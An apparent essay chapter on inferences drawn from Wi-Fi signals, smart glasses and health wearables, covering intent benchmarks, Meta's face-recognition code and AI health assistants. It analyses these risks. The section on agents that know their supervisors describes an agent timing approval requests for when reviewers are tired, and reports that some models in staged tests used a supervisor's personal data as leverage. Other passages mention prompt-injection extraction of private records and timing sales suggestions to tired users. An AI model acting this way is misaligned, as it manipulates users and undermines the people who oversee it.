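Devices could protect people from the network's owner too, by adding noise to their reports before sending them. But a router that receives a distorted report may aim its signal badly and lose data. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes rounding the angles partly at random, in a way that satisfies differential privacy, the mathematical guarantee described in the previous section. Reports keep their usual format, and in simulations the router could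 aim almost as well as before.

A device sends many reports, and if each one has a privacy limit of ε, the formal limit for n reports together can rise to n × ε. A walk in Karlsruhe produced about 40 reports, so an ε of 0.5 per report, which looks strict, could become a very weak guarantee of 20 for the whole walk. An attack might still fail in practice, but only a test on real recordings of walking people could show that. Other researchers have tried adding noise to Wi-Fi's test signals to block CSI sensing. According to Todt and colleagues, these defences exist only as prototypes on special radio equipment, and nobody knows how well they would work against beamforming feedback.

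Sending fewer reports would be the simplest change, since the router sets how often it requests them. Todt and colleagues tested this by deleting reports at regular intervals and retraining the model, and accuracy hardly fell. Switching beamforming off would stop the reports completely but make connections slower. The router's owner might accept that, but someone walking past can't ask for it and usually can't know that anyone is listening.

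## Smart glasses: what the wearer wants and who is in view

Smart glasses have a camera and microphones that point wherever the wearer's head points, so their recordings show what the wearer is paying attention to. Companies hope to use these recordings to predict what wearers need before they ask. The recordings also capture the faces and voices of people nearby, who didn't buy the glasses and may not have noticed them.

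In this field, "intent" can mean a person's next action, the goal of their current task, or a settled plan, which could be hostile. Someone standing in a kitchen might be about to pick up a knife, might want to find out how to sharpen it, or might plan to stab someone with it tomorrow. Researchers have measured how well AI models predict next actions and everyday goals, but results on cooking and shopping can't establish how well a model would detect a hostile plan.

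### Meta's test of goal inference

Goal inference means predicting what a person wants done before the person asks. It is hard to test because a video of someone in a kitchen doesn't include a record of what they wanted. A team at Meta dealt with this by choosing the goals first. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents WAGIBench, a benchmark built from 165 short scripts, each with a goal. In one script, the participant puts an object in a recycling bin with another item in front of them, and the goal is to look up whether that second item can be recycled.

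The 348 participants acted out the scripts in Meta's research glasses, producing 3,477 usable recordings of about half a minute each, or 29 hours. Each recording provides four inputs: the video, a transcript of any speech, the contents of seven phone apps such as a calendar and messages, and descriptions of up to five earlier recordings by the same person. The app contents are fictional, generated by a language model to protect the participants' privacy.

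In the first test, people and models chose the wearer's goal from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the wrong options resembled the right one, people were correct 93% of the time and the best model 84%. With less similar options, the figures were 97% and 91%. The 584 questions in this comparison needed only video and sound. They came from recordings on which the annotators had agreed almost perfectly, so these scenes were probably clearer than most.

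In the second test, models had to write the goal themselves, as real glasses would, instead of choosing from four options. Another language model scored each answer 1 for very relevant, 0.5 for borderline or 0 for irrelevant. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average of 0.55. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as producing relevant goals 55% of the time, but an average score doesn't show how many answers were relevant. The model would average 0.55 if 55% of its answers were very relevant and the rest irrelevant, or if 10% were very relevant and 90% borderline.

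Some of the scores are also generous. One item in Stanford AIMS Lab's *WAGIBench* listing shows a person struggling to draw, and the right answer is to search for drawing tutorials. Llama 4 Scout suggested searching for the phone's notes app and got a score of 1. Still, in choosing the better of two answers, the scoring model agreed with human raters about as often (76.8%) as they agreed with one another (75.2%), so its averages are probably sound even if some individual scores are odd.

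### One item from start to finish

The project website for *WAGIBench*, by Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, includes a scene apparently set at a basketball court. The scripted goal is to search for a chiropractor. Given only the video, the model suggested sharing a basketball moment with friends, which was a sensible guess but scored 0.

Adding the audio transcript changed the model's proposal. In the transcript, someone arrives at the court, someone says they are badly hurt, and a voice then says they should look online for a chiropractor and make an appointment. With this information, the model proposed searching for a nearby chiropractor with appointments available, and this proposal scored 1.

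The speaker had practically stated the goal here, so the model didn't need to uncover a hidden wish. The result is still useful, since nobody was talking to the glasses, but it depends heavily on the microphone and the speech recognition. In another item, the wearer searches a room and says "I can't find my keys", and all eight models in Stanford AIMS Lab's listing failed. One suggested looking up what to pack for a hike, because a backpack was in view and snacks were on the table. Veerabadran and colleagues trace a similar failure to speech recognition software that returned an empty transcript.

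In recordings where another input was relevant, adding it to the video improved results by up to 35% on multiple choice and 30% on written goals. Sound helped most. App contents and past recordings helped less because most of their content was irrelevant to the moment. When the researchers supplied only the relevant app entries, results improved by up to a further 12%. A calendar entry about a film helped the model look up the right showtimes. But when the calendar listed a university application deadline, the model still suggested Christmas tree decorations because there was a tree in the background.

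A company that wants to guess better what the wearer wants has a good reason to ask for access to the microphone, calendar and messages as well as the camera. The microphone is the most useful of these additions, and it also records what other people say.

### What scripted scenes leave out

The participants knew the goal and were acting it out. A script might have them look into an empty ingredient box, which is a much clearer clue than most people give when they run out of something. About two thirds of the goals were searches, and all of them were things a phone or smart device could do, unlike much of what people want in a day.

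The wearer also has a goal in every clip. The team collected 264 hours of video, of which 155 passed a first quality review, and kept the 29 hours that followed the scripts. Glasses in daily use would have to detect on their own when the wearer wants something. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that a system that decides when to act would need a new dataset with many more examples in which the wearer wants nothing.

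The models tested on WAGIBench are also old. GPT-4.1 was the strongest, and Stanford AIMS Lab's listing covers models of a similar age. Larger models did better within each family, so today's models would probably score higher, but the recent results come from other tests.

### What newer models can do

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on an easier problem, in which the wearer says what they want and the video shows what they mean. For example, someone preparing a snack asks an AI agent to add the tortillas they are using to an online shopping cart. GPT-6.1 Terra completed 87% of 200 such tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 76%. When the researchers described the final request fully in writing, the two models completed 94% and 89.5%. Given a request, the best current models can therefore usually work out what the wearer is referring to.

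Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *EgoIntent*, tested predictions without any request. They divided first-person videos of activities such as cooking, repairs and gardening into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds, and cut each clip just before its outcome became visible. Models then had to describe what the person was trying to do, why, and what they would do next. A language model scored how well each answer matched the annotators' answer, from 0 to 100. Three people did the same for 320 of the steps:

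| Question | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| What is the person trying to do in this step? | 78.3 | 59.7 |
| What is the step for? | 73.1 | 56.2 |
| What will the person do next? | 60.8 | 45.5 |

The best model was Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Predicting the next action was the hardest task for every model and for people. In 33% of clips, the human participants thought several next actions were reasonable, and in another 29% they thought nobody could reliably predict the next one. Better models could close some of the gap with people, but they can't infer a decision if the video contains no evidence of it.

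The four models that the study tested more closely mostly seem to infer a purpose from a still picture of hands and objects. Three did better with only the last frame than with the whole clip, and putting the frames in the wrong order clearly hurt only one. Adding the previous 15 seconds made three of them worse, but the number of frames was fixed, so more history meant fewer frames of the current step. A still picture works when an object has one obvious use, but it is a poor way to tell apart two people holding the same knife for different reasons.

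### Where the wearer is looking

Eye-tracking glasses provide another clue, since people often look at an object before they use it. *In the Eye of MLLM* (2025) introduced EgoGazeVQA, a set of questions about first-person videos, and tried three ways of telling a model where the wearer was looking: writing the gaze coordinates into the prompt, marking the gaze points on the video frames, and combining the points into a heat map that grew stronger as the video went on.

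Paper Notes' research summary, *EgoGazeVQA*, reports that the heat map raised one model's accuracy from 35.9% to 53.7%. The researchers designed the benchmark around gaze, so eye tracking would probably help less with ordinary requests. People also look at things they don't want. Someone who stares at an expensive watch might be planning to buy it or just be shocked by the price. Gaze data can also help identify the wearer, as the eye-tracking study discussed earlier found.

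### When to stay silent

*AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) defines intent reasoning as determining what the user is trying to accomplish and whether assistance is appropriate. WAGIBench tests only the first, so an assistant could do well on it and still be unbearable to use because it comments on everything the wearer does.

*Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests when an assistant offers help, using a benchmark called EgoServe. The benchmark marks about 3,400 moments in 128 hours of video when an assistant should step in, such as to warn about a knife or give advice about a habit that recurs over several days. A model has to offer the right type of help within 10 to 60 seconds of the marked period, depending on the source of the video. GPT-5-mini's F1 score was 4.7 out of 100. The team's own agent, which keeps summaries, images and a map of related people and objects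 from earlier recordings, scored 8.0.

These scores are very poor, but the reference answers are also debatable. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted them from existing notes on the videos and people checked them, but they aren't based on what the wearers said they wanted. In one example, the agent noticed that someone kept holding up a phone with a timer on it and suggested ways to streamline this. The timer may well have been part of the original study's recording procedure, in which case the person would have stopped doing it when the study ended.

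Tang, Liu and Yen (2026), in *EgoArgus*, looked at false alarms and missed problems separately, using AI-generated videos with dialogue. These are the three models with the best overall scores:

| Model | Spoke when no help was needed | Missed a safety problem | Missed another need for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 32% | 14% | 24% |
| MiMo V2 Omni | 26% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 11% | 30% | 47% |

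The models that spoke less often also missed more of the events they should have mentioned. A manufacturer could make an assistant less annoying by making it more cautious about speaking, but at this level of performance it would then fail to mention more hazards, such as a pan on fire.

False alarms also add up quickly. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which a model chooses between interrupting and staying silent about every eight seconds, or about 450 times an hour. If a model wrongly interrupted on 1% of those decisions, someone who wore the glasses for 16 hours a day would get about 72 unnecessary interruptions.

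Commercial voice assistants have the opposite problem, because they respond only when the user speaks, and people are mostly silent during physical tasks. In *EgoVoice* (2026), they scored at most 0.03 out of 1 for well-timed help. Unprompted warnings may be the main benefit of the glasses for blind wearers, but in *VIABench* (2026), which uses video from blind people, the strongest model, GPT-5, averaged only 28.8.

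### Hostile and deceptive intent

A wearer may also want to know the intentions of the people in view. A security guard, for example, might want a warning about someone who is planning an attack. WAGIBench, EgoIntent, EgoServe and EgoArgus weren't designed to include people with hostile plans, so researchers can't use them to measure how many such people a system would catch or how many innocent people it would flag.

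Good results on everyday goals wouldn't carry over to detecting planned attacks, either. WAGIBench's models receive the wearer's calendar, speech and past recordings, but a guard's glasses would have only a few seconds of video of a stranger. Wearers following a script also make their goals visible, which someone planning an attack has good reason not to do. Actors could play attackers in a test, but a model might then learn to recognize acting instead of the intent to attack.

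Because attackers are so rare, even a fairly accurate detector would mostly flag people who aren't planning an attack. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station and ten of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of attackers and clears 90% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 people, of whom nine would be attackers. Anyone selling such a system should have to show its false-alarm rate in the kind of place where the buyer will use it, with independent evidence of what the people it flagged were planning.

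Tang and colleagues report one discouraging result about deception. They asked seven models multiple-choice questions about real first-person videos and added dialogue that was either helpful or misleading. Average accuracy was 63.0% when the dialogue complemented the video and 18.5% when it contradicted the video, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the misleading dialogue raised accuracy by 34 to 43 percentage points in the four models tested this way.

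These models tended to rely on what someone said even when the camera showed otherwise. A model with this weakness would do poorly at detecting whether a stranger is telling the truth. This isn't a lie-detection test, though, since the dialogue could represent an honest mistake.

### Meta's face recognition code

Identifying a stranger is technically much easier than working out what they are planning. In June 2026, Horne reported in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that the magazine *WIRED* had found code for an unreleased feature, NameTag, in the phone app for Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. The feature appeared designed to identify people seen by the glasses' camera. Meta didn't appear to have switched it on, but *WIRED* found that the company had added core components as early as January.

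SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), a blog post that draws on *WIRED*'s reporting, describes an app that would have turned a face into an embedding and compared it with others stored on the phone. The app would not have notified the person it identified. According to the post, Meta's vice-president of communications, Andy Stone, called the feature "purely exploratory" and said the company had made "no final decision".

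Meta removed the face-recognition code a day after *WIRED*'s report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*; Miller, 2026, *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*). Constantin reports that the software was on 50 million phones and that Meta had claimed it "does not exist". That claim was plainly false of the code, though it could be true of a finished product.

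Meta removed the code but may not have abandoned face recognition. It controls the feature even when the face data is stored on the wearer's phone, because it can add or remove the code through routine updates, as it has already done. The same method could turn tens of millions of phones into face recognition devices without Meta selling anyone new glasses.

Storing only a limited set of faces would reduce false matches but not eliminate them. Suppose the phone holds 500 faces, the glasses see 1,000 strangers a day, and the software makes one false match per million comparisons. On average:

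false matches per day = 1,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5

The wearer would then see the wrong name on a stranger about every two days. This might just be embarrassing, but it could be dangerous if the wearer is looking for a particular person to attack or arrest.

### Recording lights and opt-outs

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a light that indicates recording. Horne mentions a report that people are physically disabling it to film covertly. Even an intact light helps only those who notice it and know what it means. It shows that the camera is on, but not whether software is identifying them or what will happen to the video later. They can refuse only by leaving or asking the wearer to stop.

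To skip the faces of people who have opted out of face recognition, the software first has to recognize them. It would need to store a face embedding for each of them and compare it with every face in view, so people would have to give a company their biometric data to opt out.

An opt-in would be better, because the software would name only people who had agreed to be named. It would still have to measure every face to find out who had agreed, but it could immediately delete the measurements of everyone who hadn't. People nearby would have to trust the company to delete them, since they couldn't check. Neither arrangement would stop a wearer from uploading the same picture to another company's face recognition service.

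Goal inference can also reveal things about bystanders without face recognition. In one item in Stanford AIMS Lab's listing, a friend thanks the wearer for getting breakfast and asks how much they owe. The right answer is to look up the friend's share of the cost, which requires the assistant to process the friend's words and infer that the friend owes money. An opt-out from face recognition would not prevent this, and the friend might not know that the glasses were picking up the conversation.

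## An AI health assistant that holds the inferences

People ask a health assistant questions directly, whereas the assistants in smart glasses have to guess what a wearer wants. The health assistant can use months or years of watch data to answer. Narayanswamy and colleagues gave SensorFM's predictions to a research system called Personal Health Agent, and by January 2026 people could also connect Apple Watch data to ChatGPT and to Anthropic's Claude. A health assistant is an AI agent if it can keep information, use other software and take several steps on someone's behalf. An agent of this kind has access to the sensor data, the inferences and the worries the person has told it about, and may later use them for another purpose.

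### One prediction on its way to an answer

Google's researchers published their agent's full instructions with one user's data filled in. The user is 34 years old, 69 inches tall and weighs 135 pounds, and asks how to improve their health. One of the 19 predictions about this user is about depression.

Software condenses a watch's record into daily averages, such as 9,028 steps, and also runs the record through SensorFM. A prediction head then returns "True" for the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on symptoms of depression, apparently predicting a score high enough to suggest depression. Software adds this result to the agent's working text, which is all the text the language model (here Gemini 3 Flash) receives before it replies. The result includes no probability or error rate, so Gemini can't distinguish a strong prediction from a weak one.

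Gemini then writes a reply of two to four sentences. The researchers told it to use the predictions actively but never to reveal a predicted number or a true-or-false flag. Instead, it should use general phrases such as "your predictive profile aligns with" and name the measure behind each prediction. A user could read that their PHQ-8 profile is a concern without ever filling in a PHQ-8.

Google's test ended with the agent's reply. ChatGPT can also create memories from conversations and act through other connected services. The first four rows of this table describe Google's agent, and the last two describe ChatGPT.

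| Where the inference is | Can the person see it? | Can they correct it? | How it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch record | Partly, as charts in an app | Rarely | Someone breaks into the account |
| Model's prediction | No | No | Someone breaks into the server |
| Line in the working text | No | No | An attacker gets the agent to repeat it |
| Reply | Yes | Only by disputing it | Someone else opens the chat history |
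| Memory | Yes, in the settings | Yes, by deleting it | It turns up in an unrelated conversation |
| Message to another service | If the assistant shows it first | Not after sending | The recipient passes it on |

The assistant's answers can also hide errors in the data behind them. The example user's height and weight give a body mass index of 19.9, which is in the healthy range, but SensorFM predicted 25.15, just above the threshold for overweight. It put the user's 10-year risk of heart disease at −3%, which is impossible. Even the watch averages include a sleep duration of 4.25 minutes, although the sleep stages add up to more than seven hours. If Gemini told this user that their heart risk looked low, the answer would sound normal, and the user wouldn't know it was based on an impossible number.

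The rule against revealing numbers has a sensible purpose, since an exact figure would look more reliable than it is. But the agent could avoid that problem by giving the prediction and saying how often such predictions are wrong.

### What the physicians rated

To test whether the predictions improved the agent's answers, the researchers used the records of 31 real people. Twelve had no diagnosed chronic disease, and 19 fitted profiles built around a common condition such as diabetes or anxiety. Gemini wrote three summaries for each person. One used only basic facts and daily watch averages, another added SensorFM's predictions, and the third added the true values instead of the predictions.

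Four physicians, who didn't know which summary was which, scored each one from 1 to 5 on its usefulness to a healthcare provider, personalization, justification, relevance and potential for harm:

31 people × 3 summaries × 5 qualities × 4 physicians = 1,860 ratings

Summaries with SensorFM's predictions scored significantly higher on all five qualities than those without them. The researchers found no significant difference between the summaries based on predictions and those based on true values (p = 0.396). Liu and McDuff take this to mean that the predictions served the agent "about as well as the real labels would have".

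The p-value alone doesn't establish that. It means that if the two kinds of summary were equally good, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 40% of the time. In an ordinary comparison of two averages, p = 0.396 corresponds to an observed difference of about 0.85 standard errors. The 95% interval for the true difference would then be:

0.85 ± 1.96, or from −1.11 to 2.81 standard errors

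The true difference could therefore be zero, or more than three times the observed one. To show equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they consider unimportant, say 0.2 points on the five-point scale, and check that the whole interval lies within that limit in either direction. Narayanswamy and colleagues tested only for a difference.

With 620 ratings for each kind of summary, the two probably did get similar scores, though the ratings come from only four physicians and 31 people, which makes the evidence weaker than 620 independent ratings would be. More importantly, there are several reasons to doubt that similar scores mean the predictions were as good as the truth.

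The two summaries didn't draw on the same kinds of information. The only true values available were metabolic markers, such as blood sugar and cholesterol. The agent with predictions also received claims about depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. It may have matched the agent with true values by covering more subjects, even if what it wrote about them was less accurate.

The physicians also couldn't check most of those extra claims. They saw each person's basic facts, watch averages and metabolic results, but no mental health results. When they rated whether the advice was justified, they were instructed to ignore discussion of predicted conditions that weren't in their data, so a false suggestion of depression didn't lower that rating. It could even have raised the personalization score, because the top rating went to summaries that combined several aspects of a person's health, and mental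 health was one of the examples given.

Such false suggestions would be common. Suppose a prediction head correctly classifies two thirds of people with high depression scores and two thirds of everyone else, roughly what SensorFM's AUC of 0.726 implies. In Google's mental health study, 29.2% of people had a high score. At that rate, the head would flag 195 of every 1,000 people correctly and 236 wrongly, and a fluent paragraph about low mood would read the same for both groups.

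The physicians agreed least about justification, the quality most relevant to whether the data supported the advice. The researchers measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when they don't agree. It was 0.653 for relevance, between 0.387 and 0.478 for usefulness, personalization and harm, and −0.088 for justification. Narayanswamy and colleagues attribute the disagreement to physicians' individual standards. The coefficient also falls when nearly all summaries get similar scores, so the low value doesn't prove the ratings were careless, but it makes them weak evidence about justification.

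The study didn't include a fourth set of summaries written with another person's predictions, which would have helped explain the improvement. If physicians had rated those just as highly, the improvement would have come from the agent having more information to include. The study does show that physicians prefer summaries with more health information, and that SensorFM can supply information that seems useful to them.

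### The same heart, different grades

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, gave ChatGPT Health, a consumer AI health assistant, a decade of his Apple Watch data, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked it to grade his cardiovascular health from A to F, and it gave him an F. His doctor rejected the grade and considered his risk of a heart attack very low, according to Fowler's column, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted.

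*WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (MedCity News, 2026) reports that the grade also changed each time Fowler uploaded the same data. His heart had not changed, so at most one of the grades could be right. *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude also graded his heart, and that physicians rejected that grade too.

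Language models choose their words partly at random, so some variation is normal. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and Google's researchers set it low, at 0.2. But they collected ratings for only one summary per person in each condition, so their test couldn't show whether the agent would have reached the same conclusion twice.

Fowler's test covers one man and a question that was likely to draw a bad answer. Step counts and pulse readings don't provide enough certainty for a letter grade on ten years of heart health. A good assistant would have declined to give one, though ChatGPT did decline to say how long he would live.

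OpenAI has since replaced both the product and the models behind it. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the newer models did better on a benchmark of difficult health tasks and that physicians tested the product extensively before release. Better answers in general are a good sign, but they don't establish that the assistant draws the same conclusion each time it is given the same watch data. Testing that would require uploading many people's records repeatedly and comparing the answers with one another and with clinical measurements. The clinical comparison is essential because an assistant could give Fowler an F every time and still be wrong.

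### How ChatGPT's terms changed in 2026

OpenAI substantially changed its promises about health data within a year. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space for health conversations, with its own memories. OpenAI dropped the separation in July. More than 70% of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside the space, and the company concluded that moving there was an unnecessary step. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, then changed the rules on training.

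| | January | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected health data | In the health space | In any conversation, with permission | In any conversation, with permission |
| Where memories from health conversations can turn up | In the health space | In other conversations | In other conversations |
| Whether OpenAI can train models on those conversations | No | No, if they use connected data | Yes, if the user's settings allow it |

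Under the November notice, inferences get less protection than recordings. OpenAI does not use the data that people sync from their watches and medical records to train its foundation models or target advertisements. But depending on the user's settings, it may use conversations that refer to this data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models. That content includes a reply suggesting that a night of heart-rate readings fits a depressive pattern, which may be more sensitive than the readings themselves.

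The promise about advertising also became narrower. In July it covered both the connected data and the conversations that used that data, while the November notice mentions only the synced data. The notice no longer rules out using health conversations to target advertisements, though this isn't evidence that OpenAI does so.

Someone who connected a watch in July had a promise that applied regardless of their training setting. By November, they had to make sure "Improve the model for everyone" was off to get the same protection. OpenAI says it may notify users of material changes by email or notification, but does not commit to it.

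The default permission changed too. In July, ChatGPT asked before it used connected health data in a reply, unless the user chose to always allow it. The default is now "Allow low-risk actions", according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. Two stricter options are "Always ask" and "Allow read actions", so the default probably lets ChatGPT read the data without asking each time. ChatGPT can also send updates when it detects a new trend in someone's data, so people may receive inferences they didn't ask for.

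When a user disconnects a watch, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has said about the data stays in the chat history until the user deletes those conversations. The user also has to delete any memories. Parents can switch the feature off for a teenager's linked account, which also removes the synced data but not the conversations.

Users can correct some of what the assistant relies on by updating their conditions, medications and family history, and ChatGPT confirms each change in the conversation. This helps with facts people know about themselves, such as a drug they no longer take, but less with claims about heart risk or mood, which they may have no way to check.

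### Who can see what an agent has concluded

People are poor at predicting what a language model can infer, even from text they can read. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short online comments and asked which of eight facts about the writer, such as age, income or place of birth, a model could infer. Participants did only slightly better than chance. Once they knew which fact was at risk, they tried to hide it by rewriting the comment. They succeeded in 28% of cases, and ChatGPT did better. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better.

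The comments were artificial, so the exact figures may not apply to real conversations. People would probably do worse with sensor data. A reader might suspect that a remark about school exams gives away someone's age, but few people would expect a week of pulse readings to reveal whether they have a job. People can also reword a comment to reveal less, whereas their only option with pulse readings is to withhold them.

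An assistant could show users a list of its inferences. This would be easy for Google's agent, because the predictions are already lines of text, and the researchers would only have to display them with their error rates. Listing the assumptions that the language model forms by itself would be much harder. While a model reads a conversation, its layers produce long lists of numbers, much like SensorFM's embeddings. Researchers can train a small prediction head, usually called a probe, on these numbers to find out whether they contain information such as the user's age or income.

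A successful probe shows that the model encodes the information, but not that the information affects the reply. Researchers can test for an effect by shifting the model's internal numbers in the direction that the probe associates with, say, an older user, and seeing whether the advice changes. A display could also use the probe's results to show users what the model seems to assume about them. But a probe makes mistakes of its own and detects only the traits it was trained to detect. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for a closed system such as ChatGPT.

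A simpler record, such as a log of every prediction, the working text that included it and the reply, would let auditors and regulators trace bad advice back to its source. In Google's example, an auditor would immediately see the negative heart risk in the log. But the log would also be another store of sensitive inferences that someone could steal. Companies could limit this risk by keeping logs only briefly, or only for a random sample of users who agree.

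Outsiders can also test an assistant without logs. They could create pairs of accounts whose watch data differs in one respect, such as irregular sleep, ask both the same questions, and compare the replies. They would need to repeat each comparison many times, because Fowler's experience suggests that even identical data can produce different answers. This method can detect that an inference influences the advice, but not how the assistant would describe the user.

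### Leaks from memory and errands

Much of the public concern about AI and privacy focuses on training, but *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on language models, points to risks that arise when people use the systems. In one kind of attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In rigorous tests on the huge datasets used for initial training, such attacks have done no better than guessing, although newer methods that examine whole documents are more successful. The attacks work much better on models that a company has trained further on a small dataset, and better still on examples included in the prompt, where each one strongly influences the reply.

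The working text and stored memories are therefore probably a more immediate risk to one person's health data than initial training is. Du and colleagues also describe attacks that extract private documents from the databases some chatbots search for answers. An attacker can do this by hiding instructions in text the system will read. A health assistant with access to someone's medical records could be vulnerable in the same way if it also reads emails or web pages.

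An agent can also leak information without an attacker, by including too much in an ordinary message. OpenAI gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. The partner needs to know the distances and times, but not about the medication that explains the slow pace. OpenAI says additional safeguards check whether such sharing matches the request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation. The company says it tests these safeguards with simulated attacks, but its product descriptions don't include an error rate for them.

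A useful test would give an agent a full health record and a set of errands that each require some of it. When booking a restaurant, for example, the agent should mention a nut allergy but not a depression flag. The test should count both unnecessary disclosures and missing ones, because an agent that shared nothing would have a perfect privacy score but could make someone with an allergy seriously ill.

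Even a low error rate adds up when people delegate a lot:

unnecessary disclosures per year = messages per day × 365 × error rate

If the agent sent five messages a day with an error rate of 1%, it would disclose something it shouldn't about 18 times a year. Some disclosures would also be hard to count because they are implied. For example, a plan with no running for six weeks suggests an injury or an operation, even if the agent mentions neither.

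### When the agent knows its supervisor

An AI agent may have data about the people who oversee it. It could learn when they are tired, distracted or easily persuaded, and use this to get approval for things they would otherwise reject. For this to happen, the agent needs data about its supervisors that helps predict what they will approve. Its training also has to reward approval or finished tasks, so that it benefits from using those predictions, and the supervisors have to be unable to notice.

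This data is easy to get. When ChatGPT asks a user to confirm that it may share health information, it can read data about that same user's sleep, medication and activity. At work, an agent with access to calendars and email could similarly have a lot of information about the manager who reviews its actions.

Predicting approval from sensor data is less certain. Given the Leiden results, an agent that relied on a watch's stress score would often be wrong, though it might detect that its user had slept for four hours. The time of day and the user's approval history would probably be more useful. If someone reads requests carefully in the morning but takes less than two seconds to approve them after 11 p.m., an agent can learn this without a watch.

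If the agent's training rewards completed tasks, it could end up making more requests when people tend to agree, even without a plan to deceive anyone. Notification software tuned for clicks similarly ends up sending alerts when people are likely to tap them. In staged tests, some models have gone further and used personal information about a supervisor as leverage. The next section examines how much knowledge of a person makes an AI more persuasive.

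The risk is therefore plausible for agents with broad access to someone's accounts and lower for an assistant that has only watch data. Employers can reduce it by keeping reviewers' personal data away from the agents they review and by assigning reviewers at random. Neither works for a personal assistant, because its user is both the source of the data and the supervisor. Fixed rules are safer in that case. If separate software always asks the user before health data leaves the account, and the agent can't choose the timing or wording of the request, the agent gains less from knowing that the user is tired.

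### Keeping the data on the phone

One response is to run the models on the wearer's own device. SensorFM's largest version has about 111 million parameters. These take up about 440 megabytes at four bytes each, or 110 megabytes at one byte each, which is small enough for a modern phone. The language model that writes the answers is usually much bigger and runs in a data centre, although smaller ones can run on phones.

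If SensorFM ran on the phone and the language model ran on the company's servers, the phone could keep the recordings and send only the predictions. The company would still receive the flag for depression, which many users would most want to keep private. To prevent that, the language model would also have to run on the phone, or the phone would have to withhold sensitive predictions from it.

Processing data on the device also doesn't settle who controls the inferences. A manufacturer can change what the software infers with an update, as Meta's face recognition code showed. A partner who knows the passcode can read the assistant's answers. Keeping every record on the phone would not make the predictions more accurate, and it would make errors harder for outside auditors to find.

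Another response is to let people keep their own health records and grant an assistant access for one question at a time. Apple Health and Google's Health Connect partly do this by letting users choose which categories of data each app can read. But when someone connects them to ChatGPT, OpenAI stores a synced copy, so the user's copy is no longer the only one. In a stricter version, the assistant would read the data, answer the question and keep nothing itself. It would save its inferences in the user's own file, with their dates and error rates, so that the user could challenge them or show them to a doctor.

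The user would still have to trust the assistant to delete what it read, unless it ran on the user's own device. Once a complete personal file exists, an insurer or employer could also ask to see it. People who have the right to refuse may feel unable to if a job or a cheaper policy depends on sharing the file. Storing only what the user needs would limit the damage, and many people don't need a guess about depression based on data from their watch.

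## Whether knowing a person makes an AI more persuasive

An AI agent that knows how someone slept and what worries them could use this to change their mind or sell them something. In the largest experiments, personal details added little to a language model's persuasiveness, which came mostly from the amount of information it could produce. Those details came from questionnaires rather than sensors. A small experiment from November 2026 secretly fed signals from people's bodies to a chatbot and found a much larger effect, but because of how it was designed, we can't be sure the signals caused that effect.

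### Persuasion, tailoring and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion is open about its goal, offers facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Coercion differs from both because it takes options away, and nudging changes how options are presented.

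Tailoring means fitting a message to the person who receives it, and it can be used to persuade honestly or to manipulate. A doctor who explains a diet differently to a baker and a nurse helps both of them understand it. A lender who looks for people panicking about money and tells them an offer ends tonight uses the same kind of knowledge to keep them from thinking it over.

Suppose a watch records four hours of sleep, and in the morning the wearer's AI assistant suggests buying blackout curtains. If the assistant mentions the bad night, explains why darkness might help and discloses that its maker earns a commission, the suggestion is helpful tailoring. If it falsely claims that only two pairs are left, the suggestion is manipulation. The case is harder to classify if everything the assistant says is true, but its maker sends the suggestion that morning because sales figures show that tired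 people compare fewer prices.

This is also manipulation by the definition above, because the company chose the timing to get around the wearer's judgement. But an honest assistant might send the same message at the same time, since curtains are most relevant after a bad night. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know what the company rewards the system for, whether the suggestion works as well on people who slept properly, and how often tired buyers return the curtains. If the software learned the timing from sales data, perhaps nobody at the company intended to exploit tired people, but the company would still be responsible for rewarding sales and ignoring how the software made them.

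Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish a harmful process from a harmful outcome. A company can manipulate someone into buying curtains that improve their sleep, and an honest assistant can recommend a useless pill.

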